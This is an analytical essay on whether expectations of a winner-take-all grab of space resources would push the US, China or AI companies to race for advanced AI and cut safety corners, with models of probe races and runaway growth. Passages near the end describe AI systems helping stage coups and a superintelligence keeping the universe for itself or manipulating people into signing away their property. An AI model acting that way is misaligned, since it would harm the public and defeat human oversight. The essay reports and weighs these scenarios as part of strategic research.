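# Winner-take-all expectations about space and the race for advanced AI

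## The belief and the race it might drive

The winner-take-all belief about space is that the first actor able to expand beyond Earth will get and keep nearly everything that anyone could ever reach. People who study the long-run effects of artificial intelligence discuss this belief because advanced AI might make such expansion possible within decades, and whichever country or company builds the AI first might be the one able to expand. They worry that someone who holds the belief may take risks on Earth now in order to come first.

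Suppose the United States and China are each a few months away from superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at nearly all intellectual work. Each government has one long safety test left to run and suspects that the other will skip it. In an ordinary technology race, the loser can hope to catch up later. But suppose both governments also think that the winner will have robots on the asteroids and probes on the way to other stars before the loser can launch anything, and that the loser will then be permanently shut out of space. It is easy to imagine both of them dropping the test. But they might have dropped it even without this belief about space, because each already feared for its independence on Earth.

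In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), the philosopher Will MacAskill and the researcher Fin Moorhouse list races for resources beyond Earth among the "grand challenges" that advanced AI will bring. They use the term for developments that force important and hard-to-reverse decisions.

### From AI to a monopoly on space

The belief is true only if AI brings very fast industrial growth and cheap probes, the leader in AI expands into space first, the leader can keep what it has taken, and keeping it benefits the leader.

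The argument about industry starts from transformative AI, which is AI that changes the economy and the balance of power at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect an intelligence explosion, a period in which AI speeds up AI research so that decades of progress fit into a few years or less. Human research effort grows by about 4% a year, while the research effort that AI systems could supply has been growing at least 25-fold a year. Once the two are about equal, the total starts to grow at roughly the AI rate, and they think a century's worth of technology in a decade is then more likely than not. Faster industrial growth would follow. Human labour limits manufacturing today, so adding machines without workers raises output only to a point. If robots can build the robots and the factories, output could double every few years or even every few months,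 and those robots could work on an asteroid as well as on Earth.

Launching the probes would also take relatively little energy. A one-kilogram object moving at 99% of the speed of light carries about 5.5 × 10¹⁷ joules. Ten billion of them, one for each galaxy that MacAskill and Moorhouse count as reachable, carry 5.5 × 10²⁷. UCAR, a consortium of American universities that do atmospheric research, puts the Sun's output at 3.86 × 10²⁶ watts, so the whole fleet needs about 14 seconds of it. This is a minimum, because it assumes perfect machinery, some way to collect all of the Sun's light, and no energy spent on slowing down. Jordan Stone, who writes about space governance, points out in *3 stages of competition for the long term future* that a probe has to slow down when it arrives, and that a laser back home could hardly slow it from across a galaxy. Still, a fleet that needed a million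 times more energy would use less than half a year of the Sun's output. *Space races*, a paper from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, restates a similar earlier result that a small fraction of one solar system would be enough to send self-copying probes to every reachable galaxy.

It is much less clear that the leader in AI would expand into space first, or first by enough to matter. Stone thinks a small head start could be decisive because of how a Dyson swarm, a very large number of solar collectors orbiting the Sun, would grow. The early collectors power the mining that supplies material for the next ones, so the swarm grows slowly for decades and then very fast. In one published construction plan that Stone uses, 99% of the material arrives in the last four years of a 31-year effort. Stone estimates that a rival who noticed the project four years into this process would need about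 80 times the leader's starting investment to catch up, say $40 billion against $500 million. One reader objected that anyone able to build self-copying industry in space could also build it on Earth, and that no serious competitor would stay out for a whole year of such fast growth. If the objection is right, competitors would avoid a year's delay because it would be fatal.

In *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), published by Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, Tom Davidson leaves open how much of the solar system a leading country would take. A country with 60% of the world's output might take 60% of the solar system, especially if other countries can see what is coming, or it might take more than 90%. In the first case, space would make the country's existing lead permanent but no larger, so "winner-take-all" would be the wrong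 name for the outcome. RAND, the American policy research organisation, describes a similar split over AI in general. In one view, rivals copy and invest until the early lead disappears, while in the other the lead becomes permanent.

MacAskill and Moorhouse think star systems are probably defence-dominant, meaning that whoever holds one can easily defend it. An attacker would have to cross an enormous distance for little reward, and the defender could spread a cloud of dust that would almost certainly destroy anything arriving at close to the speed of light. They argue this in a footnote and say they know of no standard treatment of the subject, so there is little support for a claim about permanent ownership of the universe. Stone agrees with them about old, well-developed systems, and guesses that an attacker there would have to spend about five times as much as the defender. Stone expects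 the reverse for new arrivals, because a first mover with a lead of a few years would have no dust cloud yet, and fights between spacecraft would probably favour the attacker. If Stone is right, reaching a star first would secure it less firmly than the winner-take-all belief requires.

The leader also has advantages closer to home. A latecomer has to climb out of Earth's gravity, while an established space industry is already up there. A leader might also try to stop others from launching. Forethought's *Space Debris and Launch Denial* examines one way to do this, by filling the orbits near Earth with so much debris that rockets cannot safely get through. Its summary, *Could Space Debris Block Access to Outer Space?*, is fairly reassuring about this method because tougher rocket shielding and better payload inspection would make it less effective, but it says there may be better ways to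 block launches.

Holding the solar system would probably benefit the holder in obvious ways, but the benefit of holding other galaxies is less obvious. Even at 99% of the speed of light, a probe would need something like 30 billion years to reach most of them, so no president or shareholder will ever receive anything back. They could, however, influence who lives there and by what values. Holden Karnofsky, quoted in *Space governance* by the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, suggests that whoever runs the expansion might fix these things in a way that is "stable for many billions of years". This is usually called lock-in, an outcome that becomes very hard to change for an extremely long time. Some people would want that influence very much and others hardly at all.

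### What "racing harder" could mean

An AI race is a contest in which two or more actors each try to reach some level of AI before the others, because the reward depends on who gets there first. Speed can cost safety for dull reasons. It takes time to test a system and more time to fix what the tests turn up, and a developer that skips both is ahead by that much. MacAskill and Moorhouse describe two effects. The least careful actors tend to pull ahead, so the race selects for them, and the more careful ones lower their own standards in order to keep up. (Whether a bigger prize makes either effect worse is something that formal models of races try to answer.)

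Racers already have a strong motive that has nothing to do with space. The philosopher Nick Bostrom coined the term "decisive strategic advantage" for a lead large enough to let its holder dominate all rivals together. People usually picture a military advantage, but Davidson describes how economic growth alone could produce one. If growth keeps speeding up after AI can do nearly all work, a country or bloc that starts with more than half of the world's output and stops its technology from spreading could end up with almost all output, without attacking anyone. The belief that the winner would also take space adds to this motive.

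People who worry about the belief tend not to distinguish between the several things it might encourage. The mildest is faster development, in which a government or company spends more on chips, power and researchers to finish sooner. This can leave its safety work intact, at least for a while, but it gives everyone else less time to prepare.

Being less cautious is different from spending more, because it means accepting a higher chance of disaster. An actor might put a system in charge of further AI research before anyone has good evidence that the system does what its developers want. It could do this without spending more, and a government's decision to double its spending on chips isn't evidence about whether it would skip a test.

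The belief might also tempt somebody to seize power at home. MacAskill and Moorhouse think automated armies could make coups easier, since a leader with loyal machines no longer needs loyal soldiers. Those who might try, in their view, include people already in office and people at the companies that build the machines. Davidson's argument suggests a coup could also help a country dominate others. To outgrow the rest of the world, a country has to stop its own firms from selling new technology abroad, and in a democracy many people would resist that. A small group that had just staged a coup could force the policy through, and might well want to. If the group also believed that whoever controls the government at that moment will control the stars, it would have a motive that ordinary politicians lack.

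Last, a country that is falling behind might attack the one that is pulling ahead. MacAskill and Moorhouse note that if the United States were clearly pulling away, China might have reason to use force while it still could. Writers on war often discuss the reverse case, "Thucydides' Trap", in which the leading power fights to stop a challenger from overtaking it. A lagging country that expects to be shut out permanently has much less reason to wait than one that expects to catch up eventually. An attack by the lagging country would probably slow AI development by wrecking data centres or chip factories, so a measure of racing speed would miss this danger of the belief.

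### Orbit, the solar system and the galaxies

The word "space" covers three prizes that differ so much in size that a reason to want one may not be a reason to want another.

States and companies are already competing for orbit and the Moon. According to 80,000 Hours, more than 10,000 satellites were working in low orbit by mid-2025. The United States and China both plan Moon bases and follow separate rules for lunar activity, the United States under the Artemis Accords and China under a joint programme with Russia. AI companies are interested too. Forethought's *Will We Really Put Data Centers in Space?* quotes Elon Musk's prediction that space will be the cheapest place to put AI within "two years, maybe three". States and companies can pursue all of this for ordinary commercial or military reasons, such as cheap solar power or better satellites, whatever they believe about the future of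 other galaxies.

Almost all of the Sun's energy misses Earth. By UCAR's figures, Earth intercepts about 174 petawatts of sunlight, roughly one part in two billion of the Sun's output. (MacAskill and Moorhouse write "two-billionths", which is about four times too much. The calculation in *Solar flux*, from the astronomy newsletter Bad Astronomy, also gives one two-billionth.) Human energy production equals only about 0.01% of the sunlight that reaches Earth, so using all of that sunlight would multiply present use by 10,000, and capturing the Sun's full output would multiply it by a further two billion. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare the opportunity to Russia's expansion between the mid-1500s and 1900, when a temporary military advantage helped it grow its territory 50-fold and the gains outlasted the advantage.

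Other stars and galaxies hold vastly more resources than the solar system. The reachable universe consists of the galaxies that a probe launched from here could ever reach, given that space is expanding. MacAskill and Moorhouse put it at about 10 billion galaxies with around 100 billion stars in each, or 10²¹ stars. Someone who values resources in proportion to their quantity would consider the Sun negligible, but those galaxies hardly matter to someone who wants to be powerful in 2060.

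Stone thinks that anyone who wanted the galaxy would do best to take the Sun first, because its energy would let them launch more probes sooner and stop other people's. Stone's rough guess is that the contest on Earth settles about 70% of the long-term future and the contest for the Sun about 30%, leaving almost nothing to be settled by a contest for other stars. In the discussion under that essay, Davidson wondered whether even the Sun matters so much, since one country might be able to grow enough on Earth to become dominant without leaving it. If so, an observer would have trouble telling a race for the galaxies from a race for Earth.

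The main views differ on two questions. The first is whether a larger prize causes people to take more risks when they already have so much to win and lose on Earth. The second is whether anyone with the power to act on the winner-take-all belief, in a government or at the head of an AI company, holds it.

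## The view that the prize in space makes rivals race harder

People who worry about the space prize think a country that came second in AI might never catch up. Governments would then have a reason to accept dangers they would refuse in an ordinary race.

Will MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse make this argument in a short passage of *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, first about the solar system and then about the stars.

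### How a short lead could become lasting dominance

Their historical example is Russia's 50-fold expansion, which turned a modest regional power into an empire. Regimes have fallen since 1900, but the modern Russian state is still powerful, largely because of the land it inherited. MacAskill and Moorhouse conclude that a country with a temporary technological advantage can make it last by seizing land, and they expect that countries and companies can do the same in space on a much larger scale.

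The comparison with Russia is better evidence that gains can last than that one country gets everything. Russia's expansion took more than three centuries, other empires were growing at the same time, and Russia did not dominate the world in 1900. Moscow also lost about a quarter of the territory it ruled when the Soviet Union broke up in 1991.

Space could be different because of how fast industry might grow there. Suppose two countries build self-copying industry off Earth, double it at the same steady rate, and leave each other alone until they have claimed the whole solar system. A lead of one doubling gives a country two-thirds of the total, a lead of two gives it 80%, and a lead of ten gives it 99.9%. A one-year lead therefore gives it two-thirds of the solar system if industry doubles every year, 94% if it doubles every three months, and almost everything if it doubles every month.

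MacAskill and Moorhouse don't claim to know how fast industry would double at its peak. For the early stages, they work out the return on a robot that costs $100,000 and replaces a worker paid $50,000 a year. Because the robot can work about five times as many hours, it pays for itself in less than six months. They point to fruit flies to show that much faster growth is physically possible, since flies can double their total mass in under a week in ideal conditions. This is weak evidence about factories, because a fly eats ready-made food and a factory on an asteroid would have to refine its own metals. But doubling every few months would be enough for whoever had a one-year lead to take nearly the whole solar system, provided that nobody interferes.

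The leader could pull far ahead of its rivals without attacking them. In Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better*, MacAskill puts the gain from space at roughly a billion times the energy of the sunlight that reaches Earth, which is about 30 doublings. A country that stays on Earth has to stop growing when it runs out of energy and materials, while a country in space can keep growing. Ten doublings later, the country in space is about a thousand times larger and can outbuild and outspend its rival in any field, even if the rival has lost nothing in absolute terms.

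A country that falls behind this way can't point to an act of aggression that would justify a response. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect other countries to be more likely to intervene if a grab clearly breaks international law, but those countries could do so only "while they were still able to". The leader is exposed until they lose that ability, so it has a reason to move fast and establish a presence in space before they agree on what it is doing. MacAskill and Moorhouse mention that it might deploy huge solar farms on the high seas or in space, where the law is unclear but an established presence is hard to challenge.

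### Why the first division of the stars could be the last

The second half of the argument is about places that would take years, or billions of years, to reach. By the energy figures above, sending a fleet to 10 billion galaxies would take a tiny part of the Sun's output. The cargo could also be tiny. MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that a probe needs no living passengers, only the information and machinery to start a new civilisation. Two grams of storage as dense as DNA could hold maps of a million people's brain connections, most of the text on the internet and the genomes of 10,000 species. At 99% of the speed of light, probes would reach the ten nearest star systems in around a decade. Since nothing travels faster than light, the first mover could begin settling before anyone could intercept it.

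A government that was unsure what it wanted to do with the stars could still claim them now and decide later, so uncertainty gives it little reason to wait. In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence*, MacAskill imagines spacecraft that carry an AI and very small robots. On arrival they would build up industry, including an array of radio telescopes, and listen for further instructions from home.

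If star systems are defence-dominant, as MacAskill and Moorhouse think, their first allocation becomes permanent. Under a "finders keepers" rule, MacAskill argues, the groups with the most power during early settlement would keep it indefinitely, because they would control essentially all resources from then on. If the world auctioned the stars instead, the richest bidders at the time could lock in their wealth. Owners might later trade or give away some systems, but the result would still depend heavily on who had what at the start.

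This explains why MacAskill and Moorhouse class space among their grand challenges. They define a grand challenge as a development whose handling significantly affects the value of present and future life, and they compare such developments to forks in the road. Unlike most political mistakes, a mistaken allocation of the stars might be impossible to correct, and the decisions could come within years of the first industry off Earth. They also think some chances to influence those decisions will have passed before superintelligence is available to help.

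MacAskill and Moorhouse call the default path an "all-out race to grab resources". No accepted rule decides who may take what, so each actor expects the others to take whatever it leaves behind. They hope that early international agreements could make cooperation more attractive than "going rogue to win a shot at domination". An actor that goes rogue abandons any existing cooperation and risks ending up with nothing for a chance of total control.

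The race in that passage is for asteroids and stars. It affects AI development on Earth because AI would supply the research and robot labour needed to seize them. An actor who expects the race in space to start soon after superintelligence arrives has to do well in AI first, and each month it spends on caution in AI shortens its lead in space by a month.

### Sandberg's model of two groups racing for the universe

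It is still unclear why the leader should get everything rather than just the largest share, but Anders Sandberg, a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, proposed an answer for space in *Space races* (2018). In his model, two groups start from the same place at the same time, and both want as much of the surrounding universe as possible. Their technology is as advanced as physics allows, so they can convert matter completely into energy.

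A group owns resources with a total mass R. It makes a fraction f of them into probes and burns the rest to power the launch, which gives it energy of (1 − f)Rc², where c is the speed of light. Physicists describe the speed of very fast objects with a number called γ (gamma), which is 1 for an object at rest and grows without limit as the object approaches the speed of light. At γ = 2 a probe moves at 87% of the speed of light, and at γ = 4 it moves at 97%. Bringing all the probes to a given γ takes (γ − 1)fRc². If the group spends everything it has, the two amounts are equal, and

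γ = 1/f.

A fleet of N probes, each of mass m, uses a fraction f = Nm/R of the resources. So γ = R/(Nm), and a group with twice the resources can launch the same fleet with twice the γ.

The richer group sends the same number of probes to the same places as its rival but makes them faster, so it "completely preempts" the poorer group, in Sandberg's words. Suppose one group has 51% of the resources and the other has 49%. If the poorer group's probes travel at γ = 2, or 86.6% of the speed of light, the richer group's travel at about 87.7%. At a target 2 million light years away, the richer group's probes arrive some 29,000 years earlier. They arrive first at every target, so the poorer group gets nothing that the richer one wants.

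On Earth, a country with 49% of the world's output is a great power and can coexist with a country that has 51%. In Sandberg's simplest case, that two-point difference decides who gets the universe, which gives anyone who cares about the galaxies a very strong reason to race.

If the poorer group can keep its plan secret, it can give up on most targets, put its energy into fewer and faster probes, and be first at the few places it wants most. If the richer group finds out, it can do the same and win those places too, although it then has to leave some other targets for later. Sandberg therefore limits the result to conditions of "transparency", in which each side can see what the other is doing.

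A practical limit on probe speed also weakens the result. Dust grains and radiation destroy probes that go too fast, so once both groups can reach the top practical speed, extra resources no longer make a group's probes faster. Launching may then become a gamble on whose probe survives the trip. Sandberg notes that this might lead groups to send probes that will quite probably fail, and that it makes launching first more tempting. The richer group would still be better off, since it could settle the safe targets and leave the risky ones to the other group, but its advantage would not be complete.

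### Why a bigger base beats an earlier launch

One might expect the first group to launch to win the stars. Sandberg's calculations mostly point the other way. If a later ship is faster, it overtakes an earlier one whenever the trip is long enough. With a launch delay d, a distance L and speeds v₁ and v₂, waiting pays if

L(1/v₁ − 1/v₂) > d.

On a journey of a billion light years, it is worth waiting a year to travel one part in a billion faster. Rivals that expect their technology to improve should therefore delay launching. Sandberg suggests that rational competitors might all wait until their technology is mature, and then the richer one wins. The poorer group can foresee this, so it has a motive to launch early and in secret.

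In another of his examples, a group with 80% of a solar system's resources heads straight for a target 200 light years away and gets there in 240 years. A slower group would need 361 years. But if the slower group takes over nearby stars, collects their resources and then launches a much faster fleet, it can arrive in 214 years. It has to spend between 7 and about 40 years collecting. Sandberg calls the first group's plan a major strategic mistake, since it could have claimed those nearby stars itself.

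A group that launches early can still win if its head start is large enough. Because space is expanding, galaxies within reach today will later be out of reach, so the group can settle places its rival can no longer get to, even if it travels more slowly. Otherwise, the group with more resources has the advantage.

Two groups of humans would both start building that base on Earth. The stars would go to whoever controlled most of the solar system, and that would probably be whoever had the strongest industry and the best AI when expansion began. A person who cares only about distant galaxies should therefore want the same things in the near term as a person who cares only about ruling Earth, namely chips, power stations, robots and a lead in AI. The two would differ in how much they would risk to get them. Sandberg doesn't draw this conclusion about AI, but it is the strongest link between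 his result and a race on Earth.

The model shows how much might depend on the contest for resources, but not how people would behave during it. Neither group in the model attacks the other before launch or offers it a deal, though real governments could do both. A country that could see it was about to end up with the 49% would have strong reason to bargain or fight while its rival was still within range.

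### Why a faction might try to take power at home

The same reasoning applies inside a country. If the United States, say, looked certain to win, it would still matter who was running the country at the time. A party that loses power can normally hope to regain it at the next election. It couldn't expect this if the people in office when space was settled made lasting decisions about who owned the stars and what values their inhabitants would have.

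AI could also make it easier for a small group to take over. In Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups*, Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar describe how a single person might get access to millions of superintelligent AI systems, all working to put that person in power. The systems could develop autonomous weapons without human staff who might alert the public, or hack the robots and drones the army already uses. The plotters might not need most of the army, since coups have succeeded with a few battalions when the plotters kept other forces from intervening.

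MacAskill describes a process he calls "lock-in escape velocity", through which rulers could keep power indefinitely without needing a plan for ruling forever. A government that can count on ten years in power uses them to secure another twenty, then uses those twenty to secure forty. If a group held on through the start of space settlement, nobody could then take its holdings away, on the defence-dominance assumption. MacAskill also expects the technology of that period to allow indefinite lifespans, so rulers could expect to enjoy the results themselves. Self-interest would therefore be a sufficient motive, even for rulers with no wish to shape the world after their deaths.

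A defensive motive may also tempt people who don't think of themselves as tyrants. MacAskill asks whether you would want to risk a fascist regime taking over society later. If not, failing to entrench your own values can look reckless. A faction that believes its opponents would misuse the stars forever can persuade itself that a coup is the responsible course. Its opponents can reason the same way, which gives each side an incentive to act first.

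MacAskill and Moorhouse expect this to get worse with time. They write that virtually everyone in the United States might now agree that no tiny group should be able to take complete control of the government. But they expect that as it becomes clearer who stands to gain massive power from AI, those people will do more to keep it and add to it.

In a comment under the post *on owning galaxies*, on the web forum LessWrong, one reader applies the argument to company bosses, writing that being a trillionaire "is nothing compared to being King of the Lightcone". (The lightcone is the part of the universe that something leaving here at the speed of light could affect.) The reader thinks the head of a leading AI company would much prefer being king, and could install loyal people in important positions beforehand. This is a guess about someone's ambitions, with no evidence that the person has them.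 It does show the simplest form of the argument, in which an AI company can win control over everyone else as well as money, and money is no longer the largest part of the prize.

### Who gains from an open grab

MacAskill and Moorhouse say that when an industrial boom opens up a newly valuable resource and there are no rules about who may take it, the people most willing to take it do best. An actor who waits for an agreement, or who thinks the asteroids belong to everyone, loses them to somebody else.

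Scruples also slow growth. MacAskill and Moorhouse note that authoritarian countries might expand their industry faster because they can save more of their output and are more willing to ignore environmental rules. In their toy example, automated factories can copy themselves in two years. A country that uses all of its factories to build more factories has about 1,000 times as many after 20 years, while one that uses a quarter of them to make things for its people has about 270 times as many. If the stars go to the country with the larger industrial base, the second country loses them.

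A more recent essay, Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* (2026), extends the worry to other galaxies. In a free-for-all, people might race to claim as much as possible, even if this means "burning the cosmic commons", economist Robin Hanson's phrase for using up resources just to expand faster. The winners could be what the essay calls "locust" value systems, whose only goals are to acquire and consume, because a society that used its stars to support good lives would have fewer resources left for probes.

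The essay acknowledges that the size of this advantage is unclear, and Sandberg gives a reason to think it would be small. Once a fleet is close to the practical speed limit, extra energy adds little speed, and the resources needed to get there are very small compared with what the fleet can reach. Sandberg says the analysis doesn't support the view that settling space will waste a significant share of its resources. A decent society could probably keep up with the locusts over long distances. The advantage of ruthlessness looks much larger in the early years, when everyone's industry is still compounding and a society that reinvests less soon falls behind.

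A ruthless leader could also do things that others would refuse to do. The earlier discussion of orbital debris was fairly reassuring, but Forethought is more worried about a scenario in which an actor first sets up a self-sustaining base beyond Earth and then deliberately fills the orbits behind it with fine debris. Without better shielding or avoidance, around a million tons of debris in the worst sizes and orbits would be enough to stop ordinary launches, compared with the nearly 15,000 tons of human-made objects in orbit now. Anyone who tried this would wreck the world's satellites, including their own, and would have trouble doing it quickly or in secret. For those reasons, only a very unscrupulous government would consider it.

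### What the case has to assume

The argument about the solar system holds only if the lead lasts several doublings and rivals can't copy the leader's technology, shoot down its launches or join the expansion during that time. If they can do any of these things, the leader may still get a majority of the resources, but not all of them. The argument doesn't depend on how wars between stars would go.

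The argument about the stars depends on defence dominance, which is an assumption. MacAskill and Moorhouse support it with the footnote described earlier, where they also compare interstellar distances to the difficult terrain that may have kept wars between South American states relatively rare. In the same footnote they acknowledge that popular portrayals suggest the opposite, with the advantage going to whoever strikes first. In his later essay, MacAskill makes permanent ownership of star systems conditional on their being strongly defence-dominant, and recalls that castles and trenches favoured defenders only until someone invented a way past them. *A nightwatchman on every probe* likewise covers only what would follow "if" space is defence-dominant.

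Sandberg assumes that no one can take claimed resources by force. One reason he gives is that a defender able to turn matter into energy could burn the resources before an invader seized them. The invader would have used up resources on the journey and gained nothing, so it would stay at home. As Sandberg recognises, this wouldn't deter an invader who wants to get rid of a rival. It also requires a defender who is prepared to destroy their own home. Nobody in this literature has shown that defenders would win.

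If attackers had the advantage, the first claim to a star would not be final, and being early would matter less. Rivals might still race, but to build the strongest forces rather than to arrive first. Strong defence would protect everyone who had settled anywhere, so a weaker country that slipped a few probes past the leader could keep whatever they reached. Even if defenders do have the advantage, then, that only establishes that owners keep what they have. For one owner to end up with everything, the leader must also arrive first almost everywhere. In Sandberg's model, that requires the leader to have more resources than its rival, see clearly what the rival is doing, and never be taken by surprise.

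## The view that the prize in space should change nobody's plans

Someone can accept that the leader in AI might end up controlling other star systems and still see no reason to race for them. The struggle for power may end on or near Earth before interstellar probes matter. A government could neither rule distant colonies nor get anything back from them while its members are alive. And whoever races hardest may never get the prize, because the AI might keep everything for itself or the race might end in war. A person can reject one of these arguments and still accept the rest.

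### The contest may end close to home

Jordan Stone divides the competition for the long-term future into three stages. In the first, an actor tries to dominate Earth, probably by controlling the most powerful superintelligence or by mastering machines that copy themselves. If nobody succeeds, the competition moves to the Sun, and the actor who builds the largest Dyson swarm might dominate the solar system. If nobody wins that stage either, rivals compete for the galaxy with interstellar spacecraft.

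To explain why the last stage gets almost no weight, Stone imagines two rivals around 2040 who both want the galaxy. One sends a craft straight to Alpha Centauri, the nearest star system, to mine its asteroids and build a swarm there. The other builds a swarm around our own Sun first. Without a swarm, the first rival has to use lasers on or near Earth both to push its craft and to slow it down at the end. As the second rival grows stronger, it can block the beam, either early, so that the craft never reaches full speed, or late, so that it can't stop and flies past Alpha Centauri. Rockets need no beam, but Stone thinks it would be extremely hard for them to make the trip in much less than 100 years.

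If the second stage instead ends in a draw, several actors set out for the galaxy, each with a large part of the Sun's energy, and Stone doubts that any of them could reach most stars first. So either somebody has already won by the time the race for the stars begins, or nobody can win it. The claim that nobody can win is the weaker of the two, because it conflicts with Sandberg's result that a slightly richer group can arrive first everywhere, and Stone offers no calculation to counter it.

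Earth alone might be enough to decide the matter. In an essay for Forethought, Tom Davidson compares two kinds of growth. If two economies both grow at 3% a year, the larger one stays larger by the same proportion forever. But once AI and robots can do all the work, more output buys more workers, who produce more output, and the growth rate itself may rise with the size of the economy. Davidson models this with the equation

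Y(t) = Y₀/(1 − kY₀t),

where Y₀ is a country's starting output, t is time and k is a constant that is the same for everyone. Take two countries that begin with 60% and 40% of the world's output. By the time the larger has grown tenfold, the smaller has grown only two and a half times, and the larger has 86% of the total. When the larger has grown a hundredfold, the smaller has not quite tripled, and the larger has 98%. Neither of them has left the planet.

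The equation treats each country as a closed economy. If the smaller countries trade freely with each other, they grow as one large economy, so the leader has to start with more than half of world output. The United States has about a quarter, and together with its allies it has more than half. Britain's share grew eightfold during the Industrial Revolution, and Davidson estimates that a similar rise would take the United States to about 70%.

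Davidson's main doubt is about copying, because a country at the frontier has to invent technologies that others can steal, take apart or learn about from a published graph. Most of the world's factories are also outside the United States. If American AI systems tell workers in German factories how to build better robots, those robots will be in Germany. Davidson isn't sure that even a large, well-coordinated effort to keep the technology at home would work.

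A single company might also outgrow the rest of the world, although Davidson would bet against it. It would first need a monopoly on frontier AI. If it then acquired $1 trillion of machines and factories that doubled every month, it would have $512 trillion of them after nine months, more than the roughly $400 trillion in the rest of the world. Davidson estimates that soon after AI matches human abilities, physical capital would take about a year to double, which is far too slow for this.

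Davidson suggested that what happens on Earth might settle everything. Stone doesn't find this obvious but is open to the idea that the second stage matters very little. One reader expected every serious competitor to join an industrial boom at once. Stone replied that a weaker country could still overtake the leader by moving its effort into space, because no economy on Earth can match a Dyson swarm. But Stone also admitted that having a swarm and only human-level AI would be scary if a rival on Earth had superintelligence. Another reader doubted that a weaker country could do this quietly. That reader compared today's researchers on space manufacturing, who are few and badly funded, to a medieval blacksmith who wants to run a modern battery factory, and argued that closing the gap quickly would take an effort larger than the Apollo programme, which everyone would notice.

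All this makes it likely that the decisive contest happens on Earth or near it. But if the winner also gets the stars, anyone who wants them has an extra reason to win. Davidson gives a more practical version of this point. Suppose a country reaches 90% of world output through faster growth. Eventually it runs out of new technology to discover, the others catch up, and the lead disappears. If the country takes 90% of the solar system while it is ahead, the others can never catch up. A government that expects its lead to fade might not risk much for it, but it might risk more if it could make the lead permanent.

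How much this matters depends on what the government already fears. A government that expects its rival to conquer it has little caution left to give up, but space might be the main reason to hurry for one that feels safe and could tolerate coming second for a decade.

### A founder could not govern the colonies

Alpha Centauri is a little over four light years away, so a government that sent a question to a colony there would wait almost nine years for the answer, longer than two American presidential terms. For a colony 100 light years away, the wait would be 200 years, and for one in Andromeda, the nearest large galaxy, it would be about five million.

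Haqq-Misra (2023), in *Constraints on Interstellar Sovereignty*, shows how a state could keep legal control of a spacecraft but lose practical control of it. Under current space law, a state keeps jurisdiction over the craft it launches wherever they go, although it can't claim the places where they land. But communication delays grow with distance, so whoever is on board may have to make decisions without consulting the state. No supply ship can reach them either, so they have to be self-sufficient. People also find it hard to manage any large project across generations. Haqq-Misra has in mind the probes and crewed ships that engineers discuss today. A mission run by AI might have less trouble with the last problem, but it would still be a self-sufficient settlement that makes its own decisions and has no obvious need to obey anyone.

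The economist Robin Hanson goes further in *The Coming Cosmic Control Conflict*, arguing that a powerful central government might not want colonies at all. He expects much stronger world government over the coming centuries, with rules on matters such as population growth and economic competition. An independent colony could drop those rules, outcompete industries at home and make the central government look less important. To prevent this, the government would have to control every colony forever, since a single one that broke away and kept expanding could undo its success with all the others. Hanson thinks it may be strongly tempted to ban interstellar settlement beyond some manageable distance. A ruler who cares mainly about staying in charge might therefore see a distant colony as a threat. The argument is speculative, and Hanson offers it partly as material for fiction.

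Conquest could also be dangerous at home. *Against the Empire* (2008) notes that the classical Greeks compared imperialism to tyranny, since both come from a desire to dominate, and warns that a state with massive colonisation forces may turn them on its own citizens. This gives citizens a reason to oppose a programme of conquest, though an aspiring dictator might want one in order to use the forces against them.

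Even if a colony did stay loyal, nobody alive today would see much of the result. *The Ĝ Infrared Search for Extraterrestrial Civilizations with Large Energy Supplies* (2014), a paper by astronomers who look for signs of alien industry, collects estimates of how long it would take to settle a galaxy like ours. Optimistic estimates are about a million years. A more common figure is 100 million, and a civilisation whose population didn't grow might need 10 billion. Few politicians facing an election in two years would skip a safety test for a payoff that distant.

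This argument mostly doesn't apply to the solar system. Light from the Sun reaches Neptune in about four hours, so a government on Earth could run an industry anywhere among the planets. Stone expects a full Dyson swarm to take between 20 and 60 years to build, which is longer than most terms in office but shorter than a lifetime. The collectors would produce useful power long before the swarm was complete. A selfish ruler could therefore want the Sun's energy for ordinary reasons, but it is harder to explain in the same way why he would want other stars. A government could avoid creating colonies it can't control by sending machines that only gather materials and bring them home, but moving the materials would waste much of their value and the wait would still be very long.

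A founder might not need to govern the colonies, though, if AI could do it locally. The Forethought essay about nightwatchmen accepts that rule from a distant capital would fail. If an aggressor conquered a galaxy, neighbouring galaxies might need millions of years to find out and respond. The essay proposes putting a superintelligent AI, the "nightwatchman", on every probe. After landing, it would stay more powerful than anyone else in the colony and monitor the growth of industry and of any new AI. It would also stop probes from leaving unless they carried a copy of it, so its rules would spread as far as the settlers did.

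The rules in this proposal are narrow. A nightwatchman would protect property, stop anyone from destroying the universe or causing suffering on an enormous scale, and otherwise let people live as they like. But a founder who could build one could also give it more rules to enforce. According to the essay, the plan is probably a bad one unless someone can guarantee that the AI would enforce only the narrow code. Using the same design for every nightwatchman would also expose every settled star to the same bug, while using many designs would make it more likely that at least one is faulty. So AI might let a founder bind colonies for billions of years, or the founder might launch the first probes mistakenly believing that it will.

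That would still be worth nothing to someone who only wants to benefit personally, but it could be worth a great deal to someone who cares about the far future for religious, ideological or moral reasons. Most leaders may not be like this, but the argument that leaders don't care has to hold for every leader in a position to race. The Ĝ paper criticises theories about aliens for a similar weakness, which it calls the "monocultural fallacy". A theory might plausibly explain why one civilisation stayed at home in one period, but fail because it has to apply to every civilisation at every time. There are far fewer serious contenders in AI than there might be civilisations in the galaxy, so the claim that they all think in the short term is less implausible here, but one exception would still be enough to start a race.

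### The AI might keep the prize

The LessWrong post *on owning galaxies* argues against the idea that property rights will survive superintelligence, so that shares in a company such as OpenAI could one day buy moons and galaxies. It attributes this idea to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel and the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, among others. If this were true, investors and employees would have a personal reason to want their own company to win.

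Its author replies that property depends on force. A claim to own something is an entry in a government database, and it has meaning because a state will enforce it. The Aztecs lost their gold to the Spanish, who had better weapons. A superintelligence would be stronger than any state and could keep the universe or give it to the people who built it, who might later replace it. The author sees no reason to expect it to give the universe away. Even an AI that formally respected contracts could probably persuade people to sign everything away. If there were many AIs, they might respect each other's property but not humans', much as people ignore territory marked by dogs. And an AI that cared about humanity would have no reason to preserve whatever distribution of wealth existed when it arrived.

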